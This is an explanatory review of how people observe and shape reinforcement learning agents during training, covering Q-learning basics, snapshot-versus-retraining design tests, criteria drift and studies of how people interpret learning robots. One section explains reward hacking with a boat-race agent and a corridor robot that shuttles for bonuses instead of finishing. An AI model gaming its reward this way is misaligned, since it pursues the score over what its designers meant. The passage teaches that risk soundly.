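# Human interaction with AI agents while they learn

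## Learning agents and the people who train them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores later. Engineers have used the method for board games, video games, robots and recommender systems, and more recently for assistants built on large language models. The agent's behaviour changes during training, sometimes within minutes, and people can influence how it changes. They can score what the agent does, suggest a better action, take over the controls, or watch and decide when to stop training. Research on this involvement comes from machine learning, robotics and human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers.

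### The reinforcement learning loop

For example, a robot might be in a corridor with three cells: S0, S1 and the goal. The cell it occupies is the *state*. In S0 and S1 it has two *actions*, left and right, and going left from S0 only bumps it against the wall. After every action the environment returns a *reward*, here 1 for entering the goal and 0 for anything else. Reaching the goal ends the *episode*, and the robot starts the next one in S0. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Here the policy fits in a table with two rows, but in most current systems it is a neural network.

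Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2020), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual formal description of the agent's task, a Markov decision process. It has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T(s′|s, a), which gives the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count now. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it arrives one step later and 0.81 if it arrives two steps later. The agent tries to maximize the discounted sum of its rewards. In the corridor, the robot always ends up where it steers, so T gives every outcome a probability of 0 or 1. If the floor were slippery, the same action could lead to different states, each with its own probability.

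At the start, the robot's table doesn't show that right is better than left, so the robot has to try both, which is called *exploration*. A common method is to pick a random action a small fraction of the time and the best-known action otherwise. Too much randomness wastes steps, but without any, a robot that happened to start by going left could stay at the wall forever.

One standard learning rule, Q-learning, stores a number Q(s, a) for each pair of state and action: the current estimate of the discounted reward that will follow. After each step it applies

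Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where r is the reward just received, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Let α = 0.5 and let every Q start at 0. In the first episode the robot happens to go right twice. The first step changes nothing, because there was no reward and S1 still has a value of 0. The second step enters the goal, so

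Q(S1, right) = 0 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5.

In the second episode, the step from S0 to S1 again earns no reward, but S1 now has a value of 0.5, so Q(S0, right) becomes 0.5 × (0.9 × 0.5) = 0.225. Information about the goal has moved back one cell. Over further episodes, the value of S1 approaches 1 and Q(S0, right) approaches 0.9.

After one episode, the robot prefers right in S1 and has no preference in S0. After two episodes, it prefers right in both. Someone interacting with a copy saved after the first episode would see it dither at the start of the corridor, and could not tell from its behaviour that one more episode would fix this.

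### Checkpoints, borrowed experience and learned rewards

A *training run* is one continuous process of updating a policy, from start to stop. Engineers routinely save copies of the policy during a run, and a *checkpoint* is one such copy, saved at a particular moment. When people interact with a checkpoint that has learning switched off, it is called a *snapshot*, and nothing they do changes it.

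Learning rules differ in whose experience they can use. Suppose that in the second episode the robot reaches S1 and then, exploring, turns left. Q-learning still credits the step into S1 with 0.45, because its formula uses the value of the best next action, whatever the robot did. A related rule called SARSA uses the value of the action the robot took, which is 0, and so leaves Q(S0, right) at 0. SARSA is *on-policy*, meaning that it estimates the value of the behaviour that produces the data. It needs *on-policy data*, which is experience from the same version of the policy it is updating. Q-learning is *off-policy* and can learn from steps that some other policy chose. If a person grabs the joystick and drives the robot down the corridor, Q-learning can use those steps as they are, but an on-policy rule can't use them without some correction, because its own policy did not choose them.

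A designer can write the corridor's reward as a one-line formula, but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer to a medical question. Engineers therefore collect human judgements, train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict them, and use its predictions as the reward when optimising the policy. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatGPT's training in these terms.

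Any reward, written or learned, can miss what its designers meant. *Reward hacking* is scoring well on the reward signal through behaviour they did not want. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent in a boat race that found it could earn more reward by hitting special targets along the track than by finishing. The same thing can happen in the corridor. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.3 for each entry into S1, as encouragement, walking straight to the goal is worth 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2. Shuttling between S0 and S1 for ever is worth 0.3 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.58, so the best policy never reaches the goal. With a bonus of 0.2, shuttling is worth only 1.05 and walking to the goal is worth 1.1, so the robot finishes. Even with three cells, it is hard to see by eye whether a given bonus will keep the robot from finishing.

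A language-model agent fits the same loop. Its state is the text so far, including anything its tools have returned. An action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) or, at a coarser level, a whole reply or tool call. The episode ends when the reply or task is complete. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the agent explores by sampling from those probabilities instead of always choosing the most likely token. Reward often comes only at the end, from a reward model or an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

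Unlike the corridor robot, which begins with a table of zeros, a language model has already learned from a huge body of text before reinforcement learning begins. Retzlaff and colleagues point out that such pre-training also makes the human's job easier. A freshly initialised robot moves frenetically, so a person has little basis for choosing the better of two movements.

### What counts as interaction during learning

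A person interacts with an agent during learning when the learning rule is still changing the agent's policy and the person can observe or influence those changes.

*Approving a deployed agent's actions.* An AI office assistant drafts an email and waits for a person to click before sending it. The click determines whether the email is sent, and this arrangement is commonly called "human in the loop". But if the assistant's policy is fixed, it will draft the same sort of email tomorrow whether the person approved or refused, so the first condition fails. If the company stores the clicks and later trains on them, this becomes the fourth case below.

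Labelling a dataset before training also doesn't count as interacting with an agent while it learns. For example, someone tags ten thousand photographs, and a month later an engineer trains a model on the tags. The labeller may have an enormous influence on the eventual policy, but no policy was changing while they worked, and they saw none of the changes that followed. Labelling would count if the model trained as the labels arrived and selected the next photograph to label, which is called active learning.

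Pressing a reward button during training meets both criteria. If a person gives the corridor robot a reward of 1 for its first step to the right, Q(S0, right) rises to 0.5 immediately. With only the goal's reward, it was still 0 after a whole episode. The person can see the effect the next time the robot is in S0.

Using a product that retrains on one's clicks counts as interacting with an agent while it learns, because the policy is still changing and the clicks influence how it changes. This is true even if the user doesn't know about the retraining. It is a less clear case than the button, though, because the user interacts with a fixed policy between rounds of retraining. If the rounds are a year apart, the clicking is hard to distinguish from labelling a dataset.

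Other definitions include different cases. Knox's definition, from *Interactive Machine Learning*, a course he taught at MIT in 2013, requires a tight loop in which the human sees the result of learning and gives input that affects further learning. It also requires that the human intend to teach. Knox excluded labelling systems because the interaction happens before the learning, and credit-card fraud detection because the loop is not tight. He considered spam filters borderline if they let people mark and unmark messages. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) likewise excludes websites that adapt to a person's click history without the person's knowledge. Retzlaff and colleagues define interactive reinforcement learning more broadly, including human involvement before training and after deployment.

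Requiring that people intend to teach the agent makes sense when the goal is to build a good teaching interface. It is a poor criterion for studying what shapes the agent, because the update works the same way on a deliberate rating and an idle click. The two conditions above therefore leave intention out. The resulting category includes both a roboticist with a joystick and a shopper who has never heard of reinforcement learning, and findings about one may not apply to the other.

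### Designers, trainers and users

The roboticist and the shopper do different things, and it helps to distinguish three roles. A *designer* decides what the agent should do and changes the conditions under which it learns. In the corridor, the designer is the person who chose the reward of 1 and later the unlucky bonus. A *trainer* gives signals that the learning rule uses, such as the button presses. A *user* has their own purpose, such as getting a parcel to the end of the corridor, and their reactions may or may not be used in training.

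These roles are separate from expertise. Retzlaff and colleagues sort people by what they know into machine-learning specialists, domain experts and end-users, and any of the three might act as a trainer. Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, matches five groups (business staff, subject-matter experts, operations engineers, laypeople and machine-learning specialists) to the phases of a project. He assigns all five groups to only one phase, helping the agent while it learns. In his example, a pilot can demonstrate how to fly a plane, and a layperson who can't fly one can still judge whether an attempt was good or bad, or which of two attempts was better.

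People in these roles may *observe* a learning agent, *shape* it, or do both. They observe it when they see how its behaviour changes, by watching episodes or following its average reward on a chart. They shape it when they alter its updates, through the reward, the actions, the data or the decision to stop. The shopper shapes the agent without observing it. An engineer watching a chart is only observing, but she starts to shape the agent if she halves the learning rate. Most interesting cases involve both, because what people see changes what they do next.

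Learning agents also change the people who train them. Amershi and colleagues describe the Wekinator, a system that musicians use to train their own instruments by pairing gestures with sounds. For example, waving an arm in front of a camera might produce a tone. Students who used it learned to give cleaner examples, and some changed their goals to suit what the system could learn. A professional cellist training the system to recognise her gestures discovered that her bowing was less precise than she had believed. Amershi and colleagues conclude that the user's contribution to the final model cannot be separated from the system's. If they are right, testing the algorithm with a simulated human who never changes leaves out part of what determines the result.

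### Origins of the idea

The term *interactive machine learning* entered human-computer interaction with Fails and Olsen's *Interactive Machine Learning* (2003), which proposed that users repeatedly train a classifier, view its output and correct it. Their tool, Crayons, let people with no background in machine learning build a classifier for camera images by painting. To pick out a hand, a user would paint a little of the skin and a little of the background, look at how the program had divided the whole image, and add paint where it was wrong. According to Fails and Olsen, classical machine learning assumed a few carefully chosen features, limited data, and training time that mattered little unless it ran to many days. Crayons broke all of these assumptions, because it had more than 150 features per pixel, users painted around 100,000 examples, and training had to be fast enough for them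 to keep working. In *A Design Tool for Camera-based Interaction*, Fails and Olsen report modifying traditional algorithms for speed.

Eleven years later, Amershi and colleagues wrote that interactive machine learning differs from ordinary practice in that its updates are rapid, focused and incremental. As an example of ordinary practice, they describe a project in which machine-learning practitioners grouped protein structures, met with biochemists to learn which proteins did not belong together, adjusted the parameters afterward, and brought a new grouping to the next meeting. The practitioners found this so laborious that they built algorithms that let people inspect many groupings in a single sitting. Amershi and colleagues acknowledge that models that must update immediately are often less accurate than models that can be trained for longer.

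Many users together created the reward function for Cobot, a software agent that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi count among the first systems to put a human in the loop of a reinforcement learning algorithm. Taylor, and later Retzlaff and colleagues (a group that includes Taylor), argue that reinforcement learning always involves humans, even when the finished agent works alone. At present, a person has to supply the reward function. People also pick the problem, define the states and actions, choose the algorithm, and decide whether the result is fit to deploy. Retzlaff and colleagues divide this work into four phases (development, learning, evaluation and deployment) and stress that projects cycle back through them, for instance when an evaluation reveals that the reward was wrong. Taylor criticises the view that maximising reward is enough to produce nearly every ability that researchers study.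 He grants that reward can drive a great deal of behaviour, but objects that this view leaves out the people who write the reward.

This description is hard to dispute, and Taylor expects some readers to find the questions it raises obvious, but it establishes less about interaction during learning. Someone who writes the corridor's reward on Friday, starts the run and comes back on Monday is fully a designer but has not interacted with the robot while it learned. Taylor's scheme allows for this because it separates the decisions humans must make about learning from the help they may give during it.

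Whether that optional help improves the agent is an empirical question. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi suggest that adding human knowledge to arguably any reinforcement learning algorithm will help it find a high-reward policy sooner. Retzlaff and colleagues are more cautious, warning that human interventions are not always beneficial and that people may need training and a good interface before they help at all. They add that an agent meant to surpass its teachers has to find sequences of actions that no teacher would have shown it.

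## What a fixed snapshot and a single design session leave out

Designers usually test their ideas on a fixed snapshot of an agent, which an engineer gives them to try changes on for an afternoon. This is a *design session*, a bounded period in which a person examines an agent and changes its task, tools, reward or interface. A snapshot is convenient because its policy stays the same throughout the session. But since the agent doesn't learn, the designer can't see how a change would affect its learning. And any ideas the designer would have had after the session can't go into the design. These two limits have different causes, so removing one doesn't remove the other.

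### The argument against relying on a snapshot

Let π be the policy in the snapshot and d a design, which can include anything the designer is able to change, such as a car's steering or the tools that a language model may call. J(π, d) is the average score of policy π under design d. L(π, d) is the policy that the learning rule arrives at if it starts from π and continues training under d. The argument then has three premises:

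1. A test on a snapshot measures J(π, d).
2. If the agent will go on learning under d, the designer often wants to know J(L(π, d), d), its performance after that learning.
3. These two quantities can put designs in a different order.

It follows that the design that wins on the snapshot may be the wrong one for the agent the designer will end up with.

Suppose design A scores 60 on the snapshot and 65 after further training, while design B scores 50 and then 80. Someone who tests only on the snapshot picks A for its 10-point lead and ends up 15 points worse off than with B. The order reverses because B improves by 25 points more than A, which is larger than A's initial lead. If B had improved by only 12 points, to 62, A would still have been the better choice.

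The amount of further training matters too. If both scores climb in a straight line over 100 episodes, B catches up after 40, so a designer whose agent has only 30 episodes of training left should still choose A. Someone who uses the agent while it learns may care more about its average score over that time, and B's average takes 80 episodes to catch up with A's. L therefore stands for a particular learning rule and amount of training, and changing either can change which design is best.

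The three-cell corridor can provide a case like this. Suppose the robot has finished its first episode, so it goes right from S1 but has no preference in S0, and it has two steps to reach the goal. On the ordinary floor it gets the first step right half the time, so it succeeds in 50% of episodes. The designer then installs a conveyor belt that, whichever way the robot steers, carries it one cell to the right with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it in place. The robot now succeeds in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of episodes, so the belt does better in the snapshot test. But steering makes no difference on the belt, so training can't raise this rate. On the ordinary floor, Q(S0, right) rises above zero the first time the robot steps right from S0, and from then on the robot succeeds every time, apart from failures caused by exploratory steps.

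So the two orders can differ, but the argument doesn't establish how often they do with designs that people really make. If they nearly always agreed, a snapshot test would be a sensible stand-in for retraining and would take less work. Finding out how often they agree requires experiments that account for chance. Two runs from the same checkpoint under the same design can end in different policies because exploration happens to go differently, so retraining once under a design shows only one of the possible results.

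### Twelve people redesign a race car

In *Hammers for Robots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2021) compared designs before and after further training. They started from earlier work in which algorithms redesign a robot's body while learning to control it. In one project, Schaff and colleagues had a program improve the body's measurements and the policy together, because each is optimal only for a particular version of the other. Law and colleagues asked whether a person could do the redesigning. They treated the agent as the user of a tool and had people watch it, work out what it struggles with, and build something that suits it better, as product designers do for human users.

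The agent drove a car around a two-dimensional simulated track. It earned 1,000/N points for each of the N road tiles it reached, and lost 0.1 points at every step and another 100 if it drove off the map. A car that visits every tile in 1,000 steps therefore earns 900 points. The agent learned with a variant of the deep Q-network, which replaces the table of Q-values with a neural network. Law and colleagues stopped training after 251 episodes, when the agent was still a poor driver with an average score of 326.53 over fifty random tracks, because they wanted it to have recognisable habits and plenty of room to improve.

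The twelve participants were members of the research team, labmates and friends. Each used a web tool called ChopShop. Its tutorial cast them as new employees of a firm that builds cars for autonomous drivers and told them that their first client was still learning to drive. They watched ten videos of the agent in a standard car and wrote down what it did well and badly. Then they could reshape the body and adjust the engine, tyres, wheels, steering, brakes and top speed. Each test drive they requested was a short snapshot test, in which the program loaded the saved driver, ran one episode on a random track with no training, and returned a video and a score.

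Participants could work for as long as they liked, but only in one session, and each tested between 3 and 82 designs. All twelve noticed that the agent steered badly, but they responded differently. Six limited its control, for example with less sensitive steering or a lower top speed. Two gave it more control, and four combined both approaches.

After the sessions, Law and colleagues had the saved agent drive each final design on fifty random tracks and compared its scores with those for the original car. They then retrained the agent for 250 episodes in each new car, retrained it separately in the original car, and compared the results on the same fifty tracks.

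| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the original car | 326.53 | 146.12 |
| Average gain from a new design | 56.08 | 60.01 |
| 95% interval for the gain | 6.92 to 105.24 | −92.04 to 212.07 |
| Learning rate in the preceding training | 0.001 | 0.01 |

Before retraining, the new cars raised the agent's original score by about a sixth on average. After retraining, the average gain was almost the same, but the interval was three times as wide and reached well below zero. An average loss of 90 points fit the data about as well as an average gain of 210. The scores before retraining therefore gave little indication of whether the improvement would last through further training.

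Retraining also changed how some designs compared with the original car. Design 6 beat the original before retraining but fell below it afterwards. Its designer, who had run the 82 test drives, had tried to help a beginner with a small, low-powered car that was easy to control. Design 11 was marginally better than the original before retraining, and Law and colleagues describe it as significantly better afterwards. Designs 7 and 8 did well both times, though Participant 8 had tried only four cars. Design 9 did poorly both times. Its designer had noticed the agent zigzagging on straight stretches and reduced the car's ability to turn, while most participants wanted to increase it.

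### How far the race-car results go

Law and colleagues present these sessions as pilots and did not set out to test a hypothesis. The twelve participants were a convenience sample of the research team's acquaintances, and they designed for only one agent. The five designs described above can't show how often a reversal happens, because Law and colleagues picked most of them to illustrate different outcomes.

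A bigger difficulty is that retraining made the agent worse. In the original car, its average fell by more than half, from 326.53 to 146.12. Adding the average gain of 60.01 gives about 206 for the retrained agents in the new cars, which is also far below the agent's starting average. If a new car did better than the original after retraining, its agent may simply have declined less.

The change in training settings may explain the drop. Law and colleagues raised the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01, so each update could move the network about ten times as far. They also had the agent relearn from stored experience every 20 frames instead of every 50, as in the original training. Large, frequent updates can overwrite useful behaviour a network has already learned. Law and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but nobody would choose their version of L to improve this driver. The cars that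 held up under it might not do best under gentler training.

Law and colleagues averaged the results of six retraining runs in the original car, but they report no repeats for the new cars. Design 6 may have been a bad car to learn in, or it may have had one unlucky run. Retraining the agent several times in each design, with settings that improve it in the original car, would distinguish between these explanations.

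The study therefore gives an example in which the two orders differ, but only weak evidence about why. I would put more weight on the width of the second interval than on the account of any single car.

Each participant in Law and colleagues' study had a single session with an agent in a fixed state and could not watch it learn. Law and colleagues conclude that this limited participants' understanding of how their choices would affect the agent's learning. Participant 4, for example, chose a slow car so that the driver could practise, but could not check whether practising in it helped. Law and colleagues write that, despite the practical difficulties, design for learning agents should include "opportunities to interrogate and prototype with agents as they learn". This is a sensible suggestion, but the study can't show whether it would have produced better cars, because no participant worked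 with an agent as it learned.

### If the agent stops learning before release

An engineer could object that many agents stop learning before anyone uses them. The objection is right about those agents. If a company fixes the policy at release, its users will only ever encounter J(π, d), so a snapshot test measures the right quantity. The second premise doesn't apply, because it requires an agent that will go on learning. Testing a fixed copy also has advantages, since every design faces the same agent and a colleague can repeat the test later.

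The objection holds only if users get the tested copy, with no further training before or after release. A team might test designs on a checkpoint from the middle of a training run, choose a design, finish the run under it, and then switch learning off. The released agent is L(π, d), even though it will never learn again. The same applies to a team that gives a finished language-model agent a new search tool and then trains it to use the tool.

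A little further training may not matter much. In the example of A and B, 30 more episodes were too few to change their order. A design with a large lead is probably a safe choice if the agent has nearly finished learning. The same lead is less reliable with an agent like the race-car driver, which Law and colleagues chose because it still had much to learn.

### Showing several snapshots

A designer could also look at a series of snapshots, for instance from episodes 100, 200 and 300 of a training run. This takes much less effort than arranging for people to work alongside a learning agent, and it can correct some mistakes. With a second copy of the corridor robot, saved one episode after the first, the designer would see that its dithering in S0 was already disappearing.

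How much a series of snapshots helps depends on the design the agent trained with. If every snapshot comes from training in the original car, the series shows how the agent learned to drive that car but gives no value of L(π, d) for a new one. A designer could guess that learning would go similarly in both cars, but the snapshot argument gives reason to doubt that assumption.

To get the missing value, the team has to retrain the agent under each candidate design. With several runs per design, the resulting snapshots estimate performance after learning, which resolves the objection for comparisons between fixed designs. But Participant 6's 82 test drives took only 82 episodes, and retraining for 250 episodes after each one would have taken 20,500, not counting repeat runs. The team would probably have to retrain only a shortlist, and would again face the question of how to choose it.

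Even a full set of retrained snapshots leaves out designs that change during training. Participant 4's slow car might have worked best as a car to practise in before moving to a faster one, like a child's bicycle with training wheels that come off later. Law and colleagues scored the slow car only as a permanent choice. Scoring it as a practice car would mean measuring J(L(π, d₁), d₂), the performance under a second design of an agent that learned under the first. With twelve designs and three stages of training, there are 12 × 12 × 12 = 1,728 possible sequences, too many to record in advance. A person who can step in during a run can decide which change to try next, if results arrive quickly enough and the person can return to an earlier checkpoint.

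### The designer changes too

Even if the agent will never learn again, a single session can mislead because the designer is still learning. Using J means assuming that the designer already knows what deserves a high score, but people often find this out only by looking at what the system does.

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this with nine practitioners who had built products on language models. The researchers gave them 100 tweets and a prompt that told OpenAI's language model GPT-3.5-Turbo to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet and describe them. The participants had up to 40 minutes to set up automatic checks on the model's answers using EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, asks the person to mark answers as good or bad, and then selects the checks that best agree with those marks.

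The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they also discovered their criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes *criteria drift*. Participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad answers, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people, for example, first rejected any answer that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to accept answers that were mostly proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink a rule about hashtags after noticing that some answers repeated "#Nike" while others just gave "Nike". Five of the nine participants added criteria, and five reinterpreted them.

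Early decisions also influenced later ones. One participant twice marked an answer as bad just to stay consistent with earlier marks, even though they did not believe it was bad. Two participants found it useful to mark some answers before writing any criteria, but people who graded first still refined their criteria as they graded more.

The model did not learn from any of this. Once a participant had settled on a prompt, the answers on the screen stayed the same and only the participant's judgement changed. In the notation of the snapshot argument, π and d were constant and J changed. Scores given to an unchanged system in the tenth minute and the fortieth may therefore measure different things.

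Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would settle after another hour or two, because the participants had adapted their criteria to the particular answers they saw. On this view, new answers can change criteria that seemed final, and people may need to grade again whenever the outputs change. The researchers compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as they grade a pile of assignments. Their evidence for this is thin, since only three of the nine participants went back for another round and nobody had time for many. The study shows that criteria changed within 40 minutes, but it can't show where they would end up. More than half of the participants said they would have liked to keep revising their checks.

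If Shankar and colleagues are right that changed outputs can change people's criteria, a learning agent should make the problem worse, because its outputs change at every checkpoint. They did not study such an agent, so this is an extrapolation. A designer might relax a standard early on because the agent can't meet it, get used to the relaxed version, and keep it even after the agent can meet the original. The change from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" could have happened this way, or the designer could have discovered that the first rule was too strict. The grades alone aren't enough to tell which. In a second session, with the old outputs and grades at hand, the designer would have a chance to decide which it was.

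### Systems that keep adapting

Products that learn from their users after release have both the snapshot problem and the session problem. In *Re-examining Whether, Why, and How Human-AI Interaction Is Uniquely Difficult to Design*, Yang, Steinfeld and colleagues (2020) argue that designers struggle to sketch and prototype AI systems with their usual methods because a system's capabilities are uncertain and its possible outputs are complex. They sort systems into four levels of difficulty.

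A face detector belongs to Level 1. It learns from one self-contained dataset and produces a small, fixed set of outputs. A designer can cover most of what can happen by drawing screens for a face the system finds, a face it misses, and an object it mistakes for a face. Yang and colleagues see no particular obstacle to prototyping such systems.

Level 4 systems keep learning from new data after release and produce open-ended outputs. They include recommender systems and news feed ranking programs. To draw a feed as it will look after three months, a designer needs to know what the user will have clicked on, but those clicks depend on what the feed showed, which depends on earlier clicks. Showing a new feed to a volunteer for an hour covers only the beginning of this process. Yang (2021), in *SIGCHI Outstanding Dissertation Award*, describes such products as systems that evolve with their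 users. In her dissertation, *Profiling Artificial Intelligence as a Material for User Experience Design* (2020), she judges current design methods most effective at Level 1 and least effective at Level 4.

Designers can avoid building the whole system first by simulating it. Yang and colleagues find that simulators based on hand-written rules work for Levels 1 and 2 but not for Levels 3 and 4. In another method, called Wizard of Oz, a hidden person plays the AI. According to *PromptInfuser* (2023), a paper on tools for interface designers, such prototypes lose the errors and oddities of a real system. *fAIlureNotes* (2023), which concerns computer vision, also warns that they can be too optimistic. A person playing a recommender can make sensible suggestions, but it is much harder to reproduce the mistakes of a particular model, and harder still to change those mistakes as the model would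 after learning from a thousand clicks.

Language models have removed part of this difficulty. *PromptInfuser* cites research in which designers with no background in machine learning quickly built working AI functions by writing prompts. Designers can now put a real model behind a sketch of an interface and see real errors. But writing a prompt doesn't train the model, so the prototype is still a snapshot. It shows what the system does today better than a hidden human could, but not how the system would change with use.

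Yang and colleagues built their framework from earlier research, their own projects and their teaching, and did not test it in an experiment. Its Level 4 systems both keep learning and have complex outputs, although either property can occur without the other. The race-car agent could only accelerate, brake or choose a steering angle, and it was still hard to design for. A language model with fixed weights has highly varied outputs but doesn't learn from its users. The framework is therefore more useful for explaining why designers find a news feed difficult than for measuring how much of the difficulty comes from learning.

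### Four ways to arrange the work

A team can choose whether the agent learns and whether the designer comes back, which gives four possible arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the designer can find out | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed agent, one session | How designs compare on this policy, by today's standards | The effect of each design on learning, and whether the standards would survive a second look |
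| Fixed agent, repeated sessions | How designs compare after the designer has had time to revise the standards | The effect of each design on learning |
| Learning agent, one session | How a design affects whatever learning fits into the session | Later learning, and whether the standards would survive a second look |
| Learning agent, repeated sessions | How a design affects learning over a longer period, by revised standards | Whether a changed verdict comes from the agent or from the designer |

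Law et al. and Shankar et al. both used a fixed agent and a single session. The agent would have stayed the same however much a participant did in that session. Participant 6 ran 82 test drives, far more than anyone else, and learned a great deal about how one driver handled different cars, but the drives gave no information about how that driver would learn.

For a finished policy, returning to the same fixed agent is probably the most worthwhile option. It takes little beyond the designer's time, and it allows for the drift that Shankar and colleagues observed. Letting the agent learn would take more resources to answer a question that the team doesn't need answered.

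A single session with a learning agent is more useful the faster the agent learns. The corridor robot learns in two episodes, so a designer could watch it learn from start to finish several times in a morning. An agent that trains for a week will hardly change in an afternoon, so the designer will see something close to a snapshot.

Neither study compared these arrangements. A fair comparison would assign designers to them at random, give everyone the same total working time, and retrain the agent several times in each final design. Watching an agent learn might help people choose better designs, or people might find the changes confusing and do better with a fixed agent and a table of retraining results.

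Repeated sessions with a learning agent provide the most information, but they make the designer's judgements harder to interpret. If a designer gives the agent 4 out of 10 on Monday and 7 on Friday, the agent may have improved or the designer may have become more lenient. Regrading a saved copy helps to separate the two. If the designer grades Monday's copy again on Friday, without knowing which copy it is, and gives it a 6, then two of the three points came from leniency and one from the agent's improvement.

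## Watching an agent learn

Someone who watches an agent train sees its actions, but not the numbers that the learning rule is changing. After two episodes, the corridor robot's table gives going right from S0 a value of 0.225, and after many more it gives about 0.9. The robot heads straight to the goal with either table, so its route doesn't show how far the estimates are from their final values. A robot that picks a random action 10% of the time will also go left on 5% of its steps even when it has nothing more to learn, so an observer who sees one step to the left can't tell whether the robot is exploring or hasn't yet learned which way is better.

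Watching for longer makes it easier to tell a trained robot from one with no preference. In 100 visits to S0, the trained robot would go left about 5 times, and the other about 50 times. People can therefore judge how often an agent does something if they see enough of its behaviour. Working out why is harder, because many policies and learning rules can produce the same behaviour.

### What people infer from a robot's progress

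In earlier research on how people interpret learning robots, participants usually taught the robot while they watched it, so their feedback changed the behaviour they were trying to understand. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) separated watching from teaching by using recordings. Participants imagined they were the robot's teacher but could not intervene.

Hilpert and colleagues' first study had nine participants, five of them students with some exposure to reinforcement learning. The participants watched a Q-learning agent learn a grid game in which an elf has to cross a frozen lake to reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice, and they commented on the agent's learning as they watched. The researchers sorted these comments into four themes. In a larger study, they then divided the answers within each theme into four kinds.

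| Theme | A typical remark from the interviews | Interview remarks | Kinds of answer in the larger study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | It wants to avoid the ice | 23 | Achieving the task, doing it better, learning about the surroundings, no goal |
| Knowledge | It has a sense that the second row is bad | 36 | Of the task, of how to move, of the surroundings, no knowledge |
| Decision making | It is just trying out moves | 50 | Undirected, from experience, from expected outcomes, no decisions |
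| Learning mechanisms | It links certain actions to certain states | 18 | By exploring, by feedback, by reasoning, no learning |

These counts add up to 127, fewer than half of the 264 remarks that Hilpert and colleagues collected, so the themes leave out much of what people said.

Some of the nine participants watched two full-length videos, and the others watched the same material as six shorter clips. The second group made about three times as many remarks. This suggests that breaking up a recording helps people notice more, but each group had only four or five people. Six clips also give people more natural points to speak, and Hilpert and colleagues did not check whether the extra remarks were correct.

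Hilpert and colleagues' larger study was a preregistered questionnaire with 34 people, covering two tasks with different algorithms. In one task, a cleaning robot on an 8-by-8 grid learned by Q-learning to collect two patches of dirt and reach the exit without breaking any vases. In the other, a robot arm learned to push a box of medicine across a table using DDPG, an off-policy algorithm that relies on neural networks and can handle continuous movements. Each recording joined runs from checkpoints saved every 500 episodes for the cleaning robot and every 1,000 steps for the arm. Participants could therefore miss a habit that the cleaning robot picked up and lost between two checkpoints.

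Hilpert and colleagues cut each recording into an early, a middle and a late clip. After each of the six clips, the 34 participants answered an open question on each of four themes, giving 816 answers in total. They also estimated how much of the task the robot had learned, and their estimates rose steadily in both tasks. They rated the cleaning robot as the faster learner at first and the other robot as faster later, and the robots' actual rewards showed the same reversal. People can evidently follow an agent's overall progress in tasks like these by watching it. However, both tasks had a visible goal, which both robots eventually reached. Progress would be harder to see in a language model that is learning to give better medical advice.

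The explanations changed as the robots improved. When explaining the early clips, people often wrote that the robot lacked knowledge or that its goal was to learn about its surroundings. These answers had almost disappeared by the late clips. Participants also rated all four themes as relevant at every stage, and their ratings tended to rise over time. The questionnaire had asked about each theme by name, however, which weakens the ratings as evidence for the themes.

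### Human-like explanations

Many participants described the agents as if they were deliberating. One interviewee thought the agent had realised it couldn't take the first two rows and was considering the third. Another thought it wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although the reward did not include safety. The agent looked like an elf, and one interview question was about what was going on in its "brain", which encouraged this sort of answer.

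For the larger study, Hilpert and colleagues replaced the elf with a cone-shaped robot and dropped the word "brain". People still described human-like reasoning. One participant thought the robot had split the room into quadrants and worked through them. Only 8 answers explicitly mentioned machine-learning mechanisms. But the researchers now asked what goals and knowledge the robot had, which also invites people to describe a mind, so we can't tell from this study how much of this language people would use unprompted.

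These descriptions matter when they lead to wrong predictions. The cleaning robot's table of Q-values contains no list of vases, though several participants thought that the robot had learned where the furniture was. If someone moved a vase by one cell, the robot would probably keep avoiding the empty cell and run into the vase in its new place until new experience had changed the table. A person who knew where the furniture was would look and see that the vase had moved. Nobody moved a vase, so the recordings fit a robot with a map as well as they fit one with a table.

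There are other reasons to treat the themes as provisional. One researcher did the main coding and colleagues reviewed it, but Hilpert and colleagues did not measure how well independent coders would agree. The sample was also 76% male.

After each clip, the same 34 people said how they would help the robot if they could. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) analysed these 204 answers in *Teaching is a Process*. Some participants wanted to coach the robot, for instance by telling it to make smaller movements. Others wanted to add a sensor or a gripping hand, or to make the task easier by removing some vases or always starting the medicine in the same place. A few preferred to leave the robot alone. Some of them compared the robot's performance with its earlier attempts, and one remarked that its aim had improved a lot. They could not have made such comparisons from a single snapshot.

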